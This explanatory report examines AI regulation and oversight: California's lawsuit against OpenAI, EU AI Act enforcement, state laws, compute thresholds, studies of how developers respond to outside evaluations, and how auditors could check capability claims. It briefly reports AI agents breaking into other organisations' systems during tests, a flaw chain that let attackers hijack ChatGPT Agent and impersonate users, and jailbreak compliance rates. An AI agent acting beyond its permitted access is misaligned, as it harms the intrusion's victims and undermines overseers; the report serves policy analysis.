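California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI in San Francisco on 16 November, alleging that it had knowingly developed and tested advanced models without adequate safeguards, according to the California Attorney General's Office's *It's the Golden State, not the Wild West* (2026). *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack* (Boone, 2026) describes two main claims: that the company's conduct is a public nuisance under state law because it puts critical infrastructure and the public at risk, and that its promises about safety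 were deceptive. Bonta wants a judge to order OpenAI to make changes and give up any profits from the practices.

Bonta's office had already sent OpenAI subpoenas, which are legal demands for evidence. According to the complaint, quoted in *California sues OpenAI over AI agents’ summer hacking spree* (Johnson, 2026), the company responded with "just a smattering of publicly available information", some blog posts, and redacted copies of a few dozen external messages. The complaint also accuses OpenAI of withholding details about the full range of incidents it knows of.

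OpenAI replied that the suit singles it out for a problem that every major AI lab has identified. Its spokesperson said that the company had published detailed technical and independent reports and strengthened its safeguards, and that it would keep working constructively with the attorney general. A company can publish a lot about an incident and still withhold what an investigator asked for, and a court may now have to decide whether OpenAI did.

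Boone and Johnson describe the suit without mentioning SB 53. Its most important features, the subpoenas and the claims of nuisance and deception, are ordinary tools of an attorney general. Other states have relied on similar powers. In June, Florida sued OpenAI and Altman over ChatGPT, alleging that they concealed serious risks and suppressed internal safety warnings (Florida Attorney General's Office, *Attorney General James Uthmeier Files First-in-the-Nation State-Led Lawsuit Against OpenAI*). By mid-November, at least eight states were suing OpenAI over ChatGPT. These older laws cover far more kinds of conduct than SB 53 does, but enforcement is slow, comes after the harm, and happens only when an attorney general chooses to act.

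### What Europe can demand

The EU's AI Act gives a regulator more access than the American laws do. It applies to companies that put general-purpose AI models on the European market, wherever the companies are based. The Commission's AI Office can require technical documentation that includes a model's architecture, its number of parameters, the computation and energy used to train it, and information about its training data. Developers have stopped giving the public most of this information.

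Developers have further duties if a model poses "systemic risk", which the act presumes when training took more than 10^25 operations. They must evaluate the model, reduce serious risks, protect it from theft and report serious incidents to the AI Office. If the Commission cannot get the information it needs from documents, it can evaluate the model through an interface or the source code, and appoint independent experts to help. It can also require a developer to restrict a model or withdraw it from the market.

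The Commission can fine a company up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, and can do so just for being given incorrect or misleading information. If Larkfield had an annual turnover of $10 billion, the EU could fine it up to $300 million. California would have to prove 300 separate violations and win the maximum for each to reach the same sum.

| | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act | Illinois SB 315 | EU AI Act |
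|---|---|---|---|---|
| In force | January 2026 | January 2027 | January 2027, audits from 2028 | Enforcement powers since August 2026 |
| Who has the fullest duties | Frontier developers with revenue over $500 million | Frontier developers with revenue over $500 million | Frontier developers with revenue over $500 million | Providers of models with systemic risk, presumed above 10^25 operations |
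| What the authorities receive | Incident reports and summaries of internal-use risks | Incident reports and statements of ownership | Incident reports | Technical documentation, incident reports and, on demand, access to the model |
| What the public sees | Frameworks, release reports and yearly totals of incidents | Frameworks and release reports | Frameworks, release reports and some audit results | A summary of the training content |
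| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million for a first violation | $1 million, then $3 million | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million |

The AI Office has a modest staff for this work. The Commission reported that the office had more than 125 people in 2025, and their duties range from supporting European research to enforcing the act.

### Does the law reach a test that goes wrong?

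In October 2026 the AI Office sent OpenAI and Anthropic questions about the incidents in which their agents had broken into other organisations' systems. Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) called this the first test of the rules. The Commission wanted more detail on the breaches, including whether they had affected organisations in the EU.

The European Commission had not opened a formal investigation into OpenAI or Anthropic by 6 December. Stanciuc (2026), in *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*, cites a Bloomberg report that the Commission was preparing proceedings against both companies, and that these could start that month or be delayed until January. A spokesperson said the Commission had "only sent requests for information" and was assessing the replies.

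The companies may have a good defence, because the AI Act does not apply to research, testing or development of a model before it goes on the market. Both sets of break-ins happened during tests, and Constantin (2026) reported in *‘AI must remain under human direction’* that lawyers quickly questioned whether the act covered the break-ins. Legislators reasonably exempted this work because they didn't want every laboratory experiment to need a regulator's attention. A company that faced a fine for each failed test would also have less reason to test for dangerous behaviour.

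Stanciuc's article also reports the opposing view of people familiar with the Commission's thinking, who say the incidents could count as a failure to assess risks properly during internal research. The act's wording supports this view. It exempts testing only before a model goes on the market, so a company that tests a model already on sale cannot easily rely on the exemption. The exemption also does not cover "testing in real world conditions".

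The second point is weaker than it looks, because the act defines real-world testing as a temporary trial of a system for its intended purpose, outside a laboratory. An agent that gets out by accident is in the real world, but nobody intended to try it there. The Commission probably has a stronger case over models that were already on sale, or under a company's general duty to manage the risks of the models it sells.

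If the companies' reading prevails, the AI Office, the most powerful regulator in this field, could do little about a model that its developer never releases, however the developer uses it. California's SB 53 expressly covers internal use but gives the state few powers to investigate. A developer could then keep its strongest model inside the company and send California a confidential summary every three months.

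### Testing by agreement

Britain has no comparable law on frontier models. Its AI Security Institute tests the models that companies choose to provide. The government founded the institute in 2023, after setting aside £100 million for an AI taskforce. Its American counterpart, CAISI, is part of the Commerce Department and began as the US AI Safety Institute. In August 2024, OpenAI and Anthropic agreed to give it access to their major new models before and after release. Congress allowed it up to $10 million that year, far less than the British institute had.

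Agreements can give a government institute deep access, including to models with their safeguards switched off. The institutes can draw on classified information about weapons that no university has. A company may speak more openly to testers who can't fine it, and can fix a flaw before release without a legal dispute. But an institute that relies on agreements cannot force a company to hand over a model, delay a launch or accept a recommendation, so Anthropic could decline to give the British institute its latest model.

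The White House has also chosen voluntary commitments. On 29 September 2026, President Trump published the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and the chip maker Nvidia signed. "Super intelligence" is simply Trump's preferred term for AI, according to *AISN #83* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026). Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises* reports that the signatories agreed to four layers of oversight: internal controls, internal audits, external audits and scrutiny by the company's board.

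In most of those layers, the company supervises itself. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) summarized the terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves." External audits could add more oversight, depending on who chooses the auditors and what they may publish. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) also describes the accord as voluntary, though the White House was considering giving it legal force. Unless that changes, the accord may matter mainly as evidence. If a company told its customers that it followed the accord but did not, a state attorney general could call that deceptive, as Bonta has done with OpenAI's other promises.

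Members of Congress have proposed going further. *The strongest AI bills yet*, published by Transformer in December 2026, describes three bills, none of which is law. Each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up evaluations and let the government block dangerous models. The SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft, would change access the most by placing government evaluators inside AI companies, with the legal standing that METR lacks. Most of its measures would take 18 months to start. Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require companies to get approval before releasing an advanced model, which would give the regulator a strong reason to see the model first. Representative Lori Trahan's FRONTIER Act has no binding federal safety standards. None of the three would override stronger state laws.

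### Reports the public never reads

The state laws and the AI Act all rely partly on developers disclosing information privately to regulators. Under California's SB 53, the public may see little of that information. The Office of Emergency Services must restrict reports on internal use to staff with a specific need to see them, and those reports, incident reports and whistleblowers' reports are exempt from the state's public records law.

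From January 2027, the office must publish a yearly account of the critical safety incidents it has reviewed, and the attorney general must do the same for whistleblowers' reports. Both accounts must be anonymized and aggregated. There are so few frontier developers that a detailed description could easily identify the company, so officials may have to be vague. The first incident account could also be very short, because the law defines an incident narrowly.

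Neither yearly account includes the summaries of risk from internal use. Officials may forward incident reports and whistleblowers' reports to the legislature, the governor or the federal government, but the clause that allows this does not mention the summaries. The summaries are therefore the hardest of these documents for anyone outside one state office to obtain, even though they cover the models outsiders know least about.

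Legislators justified the secrecy by saying that releasing the reports could threaten public safety or hamper the response to an incident. Another argument for secrecy is that a company that expected its summary to appear in the newspaper would have its lawyers remove anything informative, leaving the state knowing no more than the public.

This works only if the official who reads the summary can act on it. Suppose Larkfield tells the office that the risk from its internal-only model "has increased but remains acceptable". The official cannot judge from one sentence whether that is right. SB 53 gives the office no clear way to demand the full assessment or test the model, and Larkfield's customers and neighbours never learn of the statement.

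With both the public and private versions of Anthropic's August risk report, a capable regulator could have asked on the first day for a clearer public statement about the speed-up, and readers would not have had to wait for METR's review. No law in force clearly requires regulators to compare the public and private versions of a report.

Europe's arrangement has a similar weakness. The AI Office can obtain much more information than California can, but officials must not disclose trade secrets or other confidential information, and the main document developers must publish is a summary of their training content. The public learned of the Commission's questions to Anthropic and OpenAI through Euronews and Bloomberg, which both relied on unnamed sources.

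### Who falls below the line

SB 53 uses training computation to pick out the models that matter. Researchers often estimate the computation for an ordinary language model with a simple formula:

operations ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

Training a model with 500 billion parameters on 30 trillion tokens takes about 9 × 10^25 operations, just under SB 53's threshold of 10^26. If reinforcement learning and other later training add 2 × 10^25, the total is 1.1 × 10^26, which exceeds the threshold. SB 53 counts this later training, so a company can't stay under the threshold by leaving it out.

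Computation measures the effort that goes into a model rather than its ability. If better methods reduced the computation needed for a given ability to a third each year, a model that takes 2 × 10^26 operations today would take about 7 × 10^25 a year later. SB 53 would not treat the later model as a frontier model, even though it would be just as capable. A company can also train a small model on the answers of a much larger one. The small model benefits from the larger one's computation, but the law does not expressly count that computation towards the small model's total.

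This is a practical problem because, according to Kaplan, most of the Claude models released in 2026 took fewer than 10^26 operations to train. Anthropic has probably trained at least one model above that threshold, which is enough to make it a frontier developer. But the duties to publish risk assessments, report incidents and summarise internal use apply only to its frontier models. Companies are only "encouraged" to report incidents with models below the threshold, so a developer could lawfully say nothing if one of its leading models in that group did something alarming.

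The whistleblower rules are broader because they refer to foundation models in general, so a covered employee at a frontier developer could report a catastrophic risk from a model of any size. Oddly, an employee could be protected for revealing a danger that the company has no duty to report.

Computation still has advantages as a threshold. A developer can work out before training whether a model will exceed the threshold, but can measure the model's abilities only afterwards, with tests that others may dispute. The threshold also spares small companies and university laboratories from rules written for large developers.

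Outsiders, however, cannot check which developers are over the threshold. Epoch AI's estimates can be off by a factor of 30, so if it put a model at 10^26 operations, the true figure could be anywhere from 3 × 10^24 to 3 × 10^27. A regulator that suspects a company of withholding a disclosure would need the company's own records to find out whether the disclosure was required.

The EU deals with part of this problem by setting its threshold ten times lower and letting the Commission designate a model below it based on, for example, its abilities or number of users. By 1 January 2027, and every year after that, California's Department of Technology must recommend whether to change the state's definitions, considering whether outsiders could verify them. The department can only advise, so the legislature would have to change the state's threshold.

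Revenue is easier to check than computation. Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act* explains that New York replaced computation with revenue in its definition of a large developer. But a company that keeps its best model for its own research may have little revenue. If Larkfield earned $400 million a year and trained a model above 10^26 operations, California would require it to report critical incidents and to publish some basic facts when it released the model. It would not have to publish a safety framework or tell the state about the risks of using the model internally.

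## Do findings change what companies do?

The new American state laws mostly let a company decide what to do when an outside evaluator finds a fault in its model. In *AI companies' eval reports mostly don't support their claims*, Stein-Perlman (2025) doubted that even a company's own test results have much effect on its safeguards or its decisions about training and release.

### Counting the responses

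In the Belfer Center's *Do Third-Party Frontier AI Evaluations Matter?*, published on 18 November 2026, Stephen Casper, Kunal Singh, Max Kamachee and Jonas Raedler looked for public evidence that companies act on what outsiders find. The Belfer Center is a research centre at Harvard, and Casper also led the 2024 paper on the limits of black-box access. The team collected 449 evaluation reports that government institutes, academics and evaluation organisations had published between March 2023 and August 2026. They then narrowed down the findings in several steps:

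| Findings | Number |
|---|---|
| All distinct findings about frontier models | 1,120 |
| Adverse findings about an identifiable model or developer that may pose a credible safety hazard | 211 |
| Those that also met criteria for significant risk, which the team set in advance | 179 |
| Of the 179, those with a specific and proportionate public response from the company | 25 |
| Of the 179, those without one | 154 |

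The study's main result is that 86% of the significant findings had no such response. That figure excludes the more than four-fifths of the original findings that dropped out at the first cut, such as good test scores, which give a company nothing to fix. It therefore doesn't mean that companies ignored 86% of everything evaluators told them.

The researchers used the developers' own public safety frameworks to decide what counted as a hazard. A company can't easily object to a standard that comes from documents like its own. But the frameworks focus on catastrophic risks, so a chatbot giving dangerous advice to a troubled teenager might not count.

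The team also documented that policymakers had taken up 40 of the 211 adverse findings, or 19%, but only one case involved binding action.

### What counts as a response

A response had to be a specific mitigation, such as a change to the model, a new safeguard or a restriction on access. The company had to document it publicly and explicitly attribute it. Suppose an evaluator finds that Larkfield's model will explain how to disable the safety systems of a power station. Larkfield could react in several ways:

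| What Larkfield does | Does it count? |
|---|---|
| Says that it takes security very seriously | No, because it names no mitigation |
| Tells the evaluator privately that it has fixed the problem | No, because nothing is public |
| Trains its next model to refuse, and announces "improved safeguards" | No, because it doesn't credit the finding |
| Blocks the exact wording the evaluator used, and credits the evaluator | Probably not, because other wordings would still work |
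| Adds a filter for all such requests, and credits the evaluator | Yes |

The 154 findings without a response can therefore include some that a company discussed, and even some that it fixed.

In 2025 CAISI, the US government's testing institute, found two security flaws in OpenAI's ChatGPT Agent. An attacker who combined them with a trick that hijacks the agent could take control of the computer the agent was using and impersonate the user on other websites. The attack worked about half the time. That September, OpenAI wrote that it had fixed the flaws within one business day of CAISI's report, and it credited the institute.

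The same month, CAISI reported that DeepSeek's most secure model complied with 94% of overtly malicious requests when testers used a common trick for getting round safeguards, compared with 8% for the American models tested. Ten months later, the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026), which reviewed nine developers, found that DeepSeek still had no published safety framework. DeepSeek also did not answer the institute's survey.

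CAISI is part of a government that sees China as a rival, but anyone can download the DeepSeek model and repeat the test. DeepSeek can't change the copies people have already downloaded, which limits what it could do about the result. OpenAI, by contrast, had invited the testers, could change its product centrally, and had a flaw with an obvious fix.

### How many fixes could be silent?

A company has several reasons to fix a flaw without mentioning who found it. Admitting the flaw could help someone suing the company, and describing the repair could show attackers where to look next. Often, a new model may simply have replaced the old one without anyone going back through last year's reports.

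The share of findings with a public response depends on two other shares:

public responses = share of findings acted on × share of those actions made public and credited

Only the left-hand side is known, at 14%. Very different behaviour could produce it:

| If companies acted on | They made public and credited |
|---|---|
| 25 of the 179 findings (14%) | All of those actions |
| 90 findings (50%) | 28% |
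| All 179 findings | 14% |

The method of counting could also make companies look less responsive than they are. If one round of training fixed ten flaws but the company described it in a single vague sentence, all ten findings would count as unanswered. Companies had less than three months to respond to the latest findings before the study came out. The fixes that Brundage and colleagues credit to government institutes' pre-release tests may never appear in a published report.

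Errors in the other direction are also possible, as when a company credits an evaluator for a change it had already planned. That would count as a response although the finding changed nothing. Companies may also have kept alarming findings out of evaluators' reports.

The Belfer Center team concludes only that there is limited public evidence that developers consistently respond in a way outsiders can attribute and verify, which is a narrower claim than the 86% figure might suggest. This lack of evidence is still a serious problem for accountability, because an evaluator who hears nothing doesn't know whether to warn the public, and customers can't tell whether the model they use still has the fault.

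Researchers could look for unannounced fixes by repeating the original tests on each company's current models. They would need new versions of the questions, in case a developer had trained its model on the originals. If most of the 154 faults had disappeared, the case against the companies would be much weaker.

### Promises to act on a result

Safety frameworks are meant to make companies' responses to findings more predictable. If a company has promised to add safeguards or pause development when tests find a dangerous ability, outsiders can compare what it does with what it promised. Without such a promise, an evaluation only adds to what people know. OpenAI's *A shared playbook for trustworthy third party evaluations* (2026) describes outside evaluations as additional evidence for claims about capabilities and safeguards. Such evidence is useful but does not commit anyone to act.

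In July 2026 the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that works on large-scale risks from technology, reported that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or dropped promises to pause on their own if their models came close to danger thresholds. Its staff gathered evidence on 37 indicators up to 3 June, mostly from public documents, and sent the companies a survey. Seven outside experts, including the computer scientist Stuart Russell and the governance researcher Robert Trager, then graded each company from A+ to F in the areas they knew best. Each expert decided how to weigh the indicators, and the institute averaged the grades.

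Anthropic got the highest grade, a C+, and OpenAI and Google DeepMind each got a C. But the reviewers objected most strongly to Anthropic's change to its pause commitment, because they thought it had undermined safety frameworks across the industry. Anthropic had earlier committed to pausing even if nobody else did. Under version 3.0 of its safety policy, it would only consider a pause, and would decide partly based on what its rivals did. OpenAI's updated framework allows it to adjust its requirements if competitors act differently, and lets its leadership override the internal group that advises on safety. The reviewers judged that Google DeepMind had in effect cancelled the pause commitments in earlier versions of its framework, and that Meta had retreated as well.

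Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, had explained the company's change to TIME by saying that it couldn't make unilateral commitments while competitors were "blazing ahead", according to *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments*. The same article recalls a July 2024 prediction by Dominik Hermle and Anton Leicht that companies would easily discard such policies once they became inconvenient. Hermle and Leicht reasoned that investors and suppliers of computing power pay for the training and will not tolerate promises that get in the way of returns.

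Kaplan's argument has some force, because if the most careful developer stops and the others carry on, the world may get the same dangerous models a little later from companies with weaker safeguards. But a promise to pause that depends on competitors is very hard to trigger. If Anthropic will pause only when OpenAI does, and OpenAI only when Anthropic does, neither has to pause, whatever an evaluator finds. The Future of Life Institute noted a similar problem in the companies' recent statements of support for an international slowdown. The statements require several companies in several countries to stop at once on terms that others can verify, but do not define what would start or end a pause, or who would decide.

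Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) pointed out that the institute has long campaigned for aggressive action on AI risk and that several of its reviewers share its concerns. Mistral, which came last, replied that the index penalises companies that let anyone download and inspect their models, and that it is also risky for a few companies to decide in private what is safe. These are good reasons to give little weight to the difference between a C and a D. They matter less for the finding about pauses, because anyone can check it by comparing the old and new frameworks. Mistral's reply doesn't address that finding, since the company had no published framework to weaken.

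The institute also found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI had published fuller frameworks as legal deadlines in the United States and Europe approached. But SB 53 may have made strict promises riskier than vague ones, because it requires large developers to follow their own frameworks.

### Anthropic's threshold

On 10 November 2026, Anthropic stated in its amended share prospectus that it had met its threshold for AI-accelerated progress. METR had published its assessment and its review of the August risk report five days earlier. At first glance, this looks like a clear case of a finding changing a company's position.

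The five days between METR's publications and the declaration are a poor measure of how long Anthropic took to react. Anthropic had redacted METR's assessment before publication, so it must already have known METR's conclusions. It had also warned investors a few days earlier that it might soon meet the threshold, which suggests its staff were already close to a decision.

Anthropic gave a different reason for the decision, saying it was relying on what it expected from future models and on its overall rate of progress, not on what it had observed from current models. Its safety policy permits a decision on those grounds. This reasoning also meant that Anthropic didn't have to say its August report had been wrong, because a new forecast doesn't contradict what the report had measured.

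The forecast and METR's work are hard to separate. METR had studied Anthropic's overall rate of progress, which is part of the company's stated reason, and had seen its forecasts for a future model. But these were Anthropic's own data, so its staff could have reached the same conclusion without METR, and perhaps did.

The share sale is another possible explanation, because Anthropic's shares began trading only nine days after the declaration. Once METR had said publicly that the company might already have crossed the threshold, a prospectus saying it had not would have been awkward for Anthropic's lawyers. If so, METR's review mattered mainly because the risk of investor lawsuits gave the company a reason to take it seriously. Dated drafts of Anthropic's decision would show whether its staff changed their minds after reading METR's conclusions, but the company has not published any.

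The declaration would not count as a response under the Belfer Center's definition, even if METR had caused it. Anthropic did not credit METR in its stated reason, and a declaration is not a change to a model, a safeguard or a restriction on access. The declaration gave investors important information but did not in itself make any model safer.

### When companies do act

Publicity alone is clearly not enough to change what companies do, because all 449 reports in the Belfer Center study were public. It seems to work better when outsiders can understand the problem without technical help and the company can fix it easily. For example, OpenAI dropped its restrictive exit agreements within a week of Piper's first story. That required lawyers and an apology, but no change to a model.

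Companies also respond to findings they have asked for. Anthropic, for example, improved its sabotage report in response to METR's draft review. An invited evaluator can explain a problem to the people able to fix it, and they can do so before the press reports it. But a company may invite outsiders to look mainly at problems it expects it can fix, so we can't conclude that the invitation itself makes the company more responsive.

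Even when a company invites outside testing, the findings can come too late to affect its early internal use of a model. OpenAI was the only company to tell the Future of Life Institute how its outside testing related to its internal use of models. It said that the testing finished only after a period of broad internal use, though evaluators could still influence the public release.

Whistleblowing policies show how hard it is to credit a change to outside pressure. In the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Report Summer 2025* (2025), OpenAI was the only company to have published its policy. A year later Anthropic had published one too, while Google DeepMind and Meta had only shared details in the institute's survey or published related material, such as a harassment policy with an anonymous hotline. The institute's grades may have encouraged this, but SB 53 had also begun to require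 large developers to provide anonymous reporting channels. Max Tegmark, who chairs the institute, told Axios that its survey was "already having an impact in internal discussions", citing the five of nine companies that had filled it in. That is weak evidence, because filling in a form takes far less effort than adding a safeguard, and for the first time xAI declined to complete it.

Governments get the fastest results when they use their powers. Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 to the public in June 2026, and within days the US Commerce Department ordered it suspended on national security grounds. *AISN #77* (Hiscott, Blair and Hendrycks, 2026) reports that OpenAI then limited the first preview of GPT-5.6 to "trusted partners" at the government's request, so that officials could assess what the model could do. OpenAI released it publicly on 9 July. No outside evaluator had to persuade either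 company that there was a problem. Anthropic itself had reported that its related Mythos system could find and exploit thousands of unknown software flaws, in some cases for under $50 a run.

Outsiders can also take their evidence to someone with legal powers. Newsroom America's *OpenAI's Child Safety Promises Fail in 41% of ChatGPT Responses, Report Finds* (2026) describes a test in which a nonprofit's researchers posed as children. They judged 41% of ChatGPT's answers harmful, and 82% when they used simple tricks to get around the safeguards. OpenAI had promised to notify parents when a child seemed to be in crisis, but the researchers found ChatGPT almost never did. The group says its earlier research is helping Oregon, which had sued OpenAI the week before for allegedly endangering children and misleading parents. The court has not yet assessed the evidence.

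Cost probably explains a good deal of the rest. A pause would be among the most expensive things a frontier developer could promise, and it is the promise that all four companies weakened. Companies have sometimes taken expensive steps anyway. Anthropic gave up a Pentagon contract rather than allow unrestricted use of its model, citing autonomous weapons and domestic surveillance. After AI agents broke into outside systems in the summer of 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic both reported slowing part of their training to improve safety, which must have cost them a lot. They were responding to real break-ins that had victims and angered regulators, not to a warning in an evaluator's report.

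A company could sign a contract requiring it to act on an evaluator's findings. *Who Can Say No?* (2026) argues that such a contract would be least effective in the most important cases, because a laboratory told to stop work worth years of effort could withdraw, restructure or move the work abroad. The paper proposes that investors, insurers, cloud providers and customers provide money, insurance and computing power only to companies that accept supervision. Ignoring a finding would then be expensive for companies that depend on them, though the paper accepts that only legislation will bind a company that refuses to cooperate.

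## What would an independent watchdog need to check a capability claim?

Investors, insurers and regulators can act on a finding only after someone has established it. Suppose Larkfield, the invented developer, announces that AI has doubled the speed of its research. To test this claim, an auditor would need a definition of research speed, a baseline, internal data, the unreleased models, interviews, records of computing power, and the freedom to report the result.

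### Testing one claim

"Speed" could mean several things, and Anthropic's figures vary widely depending on what they measure. The Decoder, a technology news site, reports that Anthropic's developers produced eight times as much code on average in the second quarter of 2026 as before coding agents arrived. In a March survey of 130 employees, the median estimate was that the Mythos Preview model had quadrupled output. Anthropic said the eightfold figure almost certainly overstated the true productivity gain, which it thought was a bit below fourfold. In August it estimated that its research as a whole had sped up by a factor of just under two. All of these figures could be accurate, so an auditor would make Larkfield say exactly what had doubled before looking at any data.

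Code output is an especially poor guide to research speed. Suppose a researcher spends half the week programming and half on everything else, and each result needs a fixed amount of both. Even if AI made the programming instant, the researcher could finish at most twice as many results and would write at most twice as much code. An eightfold rise would mean people were writing far more code for each result. Thomas Kwa of METR has tried to estimate the speed-up for Anthropic's researchers from the company's code output, but others at METR disagree with the assumptions.

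The baseline matters as much as the definition. If Larkfield doubled both its research staff and its computing power for experiments in a year, Tadepalli's formula implies that its research could go twice as fast with no help from AI. The auditor therefore has to compare Larkfield's speed with the speed it would have had without AI, which nobody can observe.

A randomised trial comes closest to what a watchdog would need. METR's *Progress Report* (2025) describes one that had enrolled about 40 software developers and tracked about 300 tasks. Suppose two-thirds of tasks take between a third and three times the typical time. With 300 independent tasks, half done with AI and half without, a measured doubling of speed would have a 95% confidence interval of roughly 1.6 to 2.6. A trial of that size could show that AI helps a lot, but could not distinguish a factor of 1.8 from a factor of two.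 It would also measure only how fast people finish tasks, and research may not speed up as much if researchers then have to wait for a training run.

An auditor needs internal data detailed enough to redo the company's calculations. For example, Larkfield might have ten projects that would each take 12 weeks without AI. With AI, two of them take two weeks and the other eight still take 12. The average speed-up per project is two, because two projects went six times as fast and eight did not change. An auditor who saw only that average would confirm a claimed twofold speed-up, even though the total work had fallen only from 120 weeks to 100, a speed-up of 1.2.

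If Larkfield measures its progress by what its models can do, the most recent evidence comes from models that only its staff can use. METR relied on Anthropic's scores for such models in its November assessment. A stricter auditor would rerun a sample of the tests and check that it was testing the same model the staff use. Brundage and colleagues warn of "portfolio blindness", in which an auditor examines a company's best-behaved system and assumes the rest are like it.

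Interviews help an auditor understand what the records leave out, such as whether a project sped up because of AI or because a better manager took over. The auditor should choose whom to interview, since Larkfield would suggest its most enthusiastic AI users.

Computing power is harder to check. Larkfield's extra chips are the main alternative explanation for its progress, so the auditor needs to know how many it had and what they were used for. Brundage and colleagues call tracking this "compute accounting". They concede that it is technically difficult and that auditors will probably have to trust companies' figures in all but the most demanding audits. An auditor could therefore establish that Larkfield's research had sped up but still have to take Larkfield's word for how much of the speedup came from AI.

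Finally, the auditor has to be free to report its findings. METR cannot appeal when a company removes its evidence. Brundage and colleagues propose sending disputes over redactions to arbitration. They also propose that auditors, like accountants, draw adverse inferences when a company refuses access without a good reason. If Larkfield withheld its chip records, it could not expect a favourable report based only on what it chose to share.

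### Four levels of assurance

A partial check can still be useful if readers know how much it covered. Brundage and colleagues propose audits of a developer's safety and security claims and practices. Larkfield's claim qualifies if faster research counts as a safety matter, as it does under Anthropic's policy. If Larkfield made the claim only to impress customers, it would fall outside the scheme, though an auditor could test it in the same way.

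The scheme has four AI Assurance Levels. The conclusions in this table apply them to Larkfield:

| Level | Length and access | What an auditor might conclude | What could still be wrong | Rough cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1, limited | Weeks to a few months; use of several model versions, some internal documents, company statements | "We found no glaring problem with the claim" | The documents may not match what staff do | $300,000–$600,000 |
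| 2, moderate | Months; partial view of the models' workings, samples of training logs, computing records, interviews across the company | "We reran a sample of Larkfield's tests and got the same results" | Problems in anything the auditor did not sample, or a hidden training run | $1 million or more |
| 3, high | Several years; all models and records, with continuous monitoring | "No large undisclosed training run explains the gain" | Very sophisticated deception | Several million dollars a year |
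| 4, very high | Continuous; tamper-evident logs, surprise inspections, several independent teams | "The claim holds even if Larkfield has tried to deceive us" | Completely new methods of evasion | Several million dollars a year |

An auditor at the first two levels can catch mistakes and carelessness but would probably miss deliberate fraud. Brundage and colleagues count METR's 2025 review of Anthropic's sabotage report among the first level 1 audits. METR's November assessment matched level 2 in duration and interviews but did not include running the unreleased models. Brundage and colleagues recommend level 1 as a minimum for frontier AI and level 2 as a near-term goal for the leading companies. In January, they thought level 3 might become possible in early 2027 and level 4 late that year, if large investments began soon.

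The main technical obstacle at the upper levels is completeness. An auditor can check every document a company provides and still not know whether there are others. Brundage and colleagues suggest paying whistleblowers who reveal hidden computing power, and developing cryptographic methods that let a company prove how it trained a model without showing the training data. Results also go out of date quickly. If Larkfield's speed-up was twofold in March, a new model could make it threefold by June. Brundage and colleagues therefore want each certificate to state the conditions under which it lapses.

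The other obstacles concern the market for audits. Strict standards can reduce an audit to box-ticking, while loose ones let companies shop around for a lenient auditor. Auditors are too few, and some developers sell nothing, so they have little commercial reason to hire one. A small auditor might also refuse the riskiest companies for fear of being sued if its report lowered a company's share price. Brundage and colleagues propose giving some legal protection to auditors who follow good practice.

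Many of the paper's authors work at organisations that could do this auditing, including METR, Apollo Research and Transluce, so they have an interest in a larger market for audits. They acknowledge how uncertain their cost estimates are, and nobody has yet tested those estimates by completing an audit at the upper levels.

### Finding the people

Cambridge mathematician Maurice Chiodo told Krywko that an audit team needs someone to match each role in the development team, and cannot audit any role it lacks. For Larkfield's claim, that means people who have run pretraining, reinforcement learning and large computing clusters. The team would also need a statistician and someone who can tell whether an interviewee is being evasive.

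A watchdog would need expert staff, and few such people work outside the AI companies. Brundage and colleagues estimated in January 2026 that the specialist evaluators and government institutes together had only a few hundred full-time staff working on frontier AI. The British institute had more than 100 technical staff, and Apollo Research had 15 to 20.

METR's November assessment took two and a half people eleven weeks, or about half a person-year of work. Anthropic employs thousands of people. Even if it had only 2,000, they would have put in about 420 person-years in that time, 800 times as much, and METR's fifteen interviews would have reached fewer than 1% of them.

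This comparison makes the shortage look worse than it is, because an auditor only has to check research, not repeat it. Accountants don't need as many staff as a supermarket to audit its sales. But supermarkets record their sales in a standard form, while AI companies have no standard way to record research speed, so METR had to work out what to measure as well as measure it.

Pay makes recruitment harder. A few AI researchers have had pay packages worth hundreds of millions of dollars, more than ten times what METR was seeking for its three main programmes in 2026. For this reason, Brundage and colleagues want any official overseer of auditors to pay more than government salaries. Some people will accept less for work they think matters, as METR's staff presumably do, but relying on this is risky for regulators that need hundreds of such people.

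The people who best understand the companies have often worked for them. METR, for example, hired the economist Tom Cunningham from OpenAI. But such ties can be awkward. *A FINRA for AI?* (Kahn, 2026) reports that the Trump administration replaced its first choice to lead CAISI, Colin Burns, because he had once worked for Anthropic. Burns's successor, Chris Fall, resigned in July after about three months. Brundage and colleagues propose a more practical compromise. Recent company employees could work on narrow technical parts of an audit but not lead it, and lead auditors would hold no direct stake in the company.

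### Money and security

Evaluators' budgets are small by the industry's standards. METR said each of its three main programmes could make good use of about $5 million in 2026, or $15 million in all. The think tank Third Way also gives a figure of $15 million for CAISI. The British institute has £66 million a year.

The industry could easily pay for much more auditing. If a level 3 audit cost $5 million a year, auditing five companies would cost $25 million. Anthropic alone expects to spend an average of at least $200 million a year on its evaluation work with Accenture. It is harder to fund auditors without giving the companies influence over them. In accounting, a common warning sign is a single client that provides more than 10% or 15% of a firm's fees. An AI auditor with five equal clients would get 20% from each. It would need at least seven to get below 15%, and there are barely that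 many frontier developers. At level 3, Brundage and colleagues would not allow the audited company to pay at all, which would rule out Anthropic's arrangement with Accenture.

Running the models is a large hidden cost. METR (2026) disclosed that thieves stole one of its access keys in March and used about $600,000 of model credits over three weeks. METR was slow to notice partly because its own tests routinely use so much. It had also received the credits free from the developer, so it had no bill to alert it and no spending limit on the key. An evaluator paying for $600,000 of usage every three weeks would need about $10 million a year.

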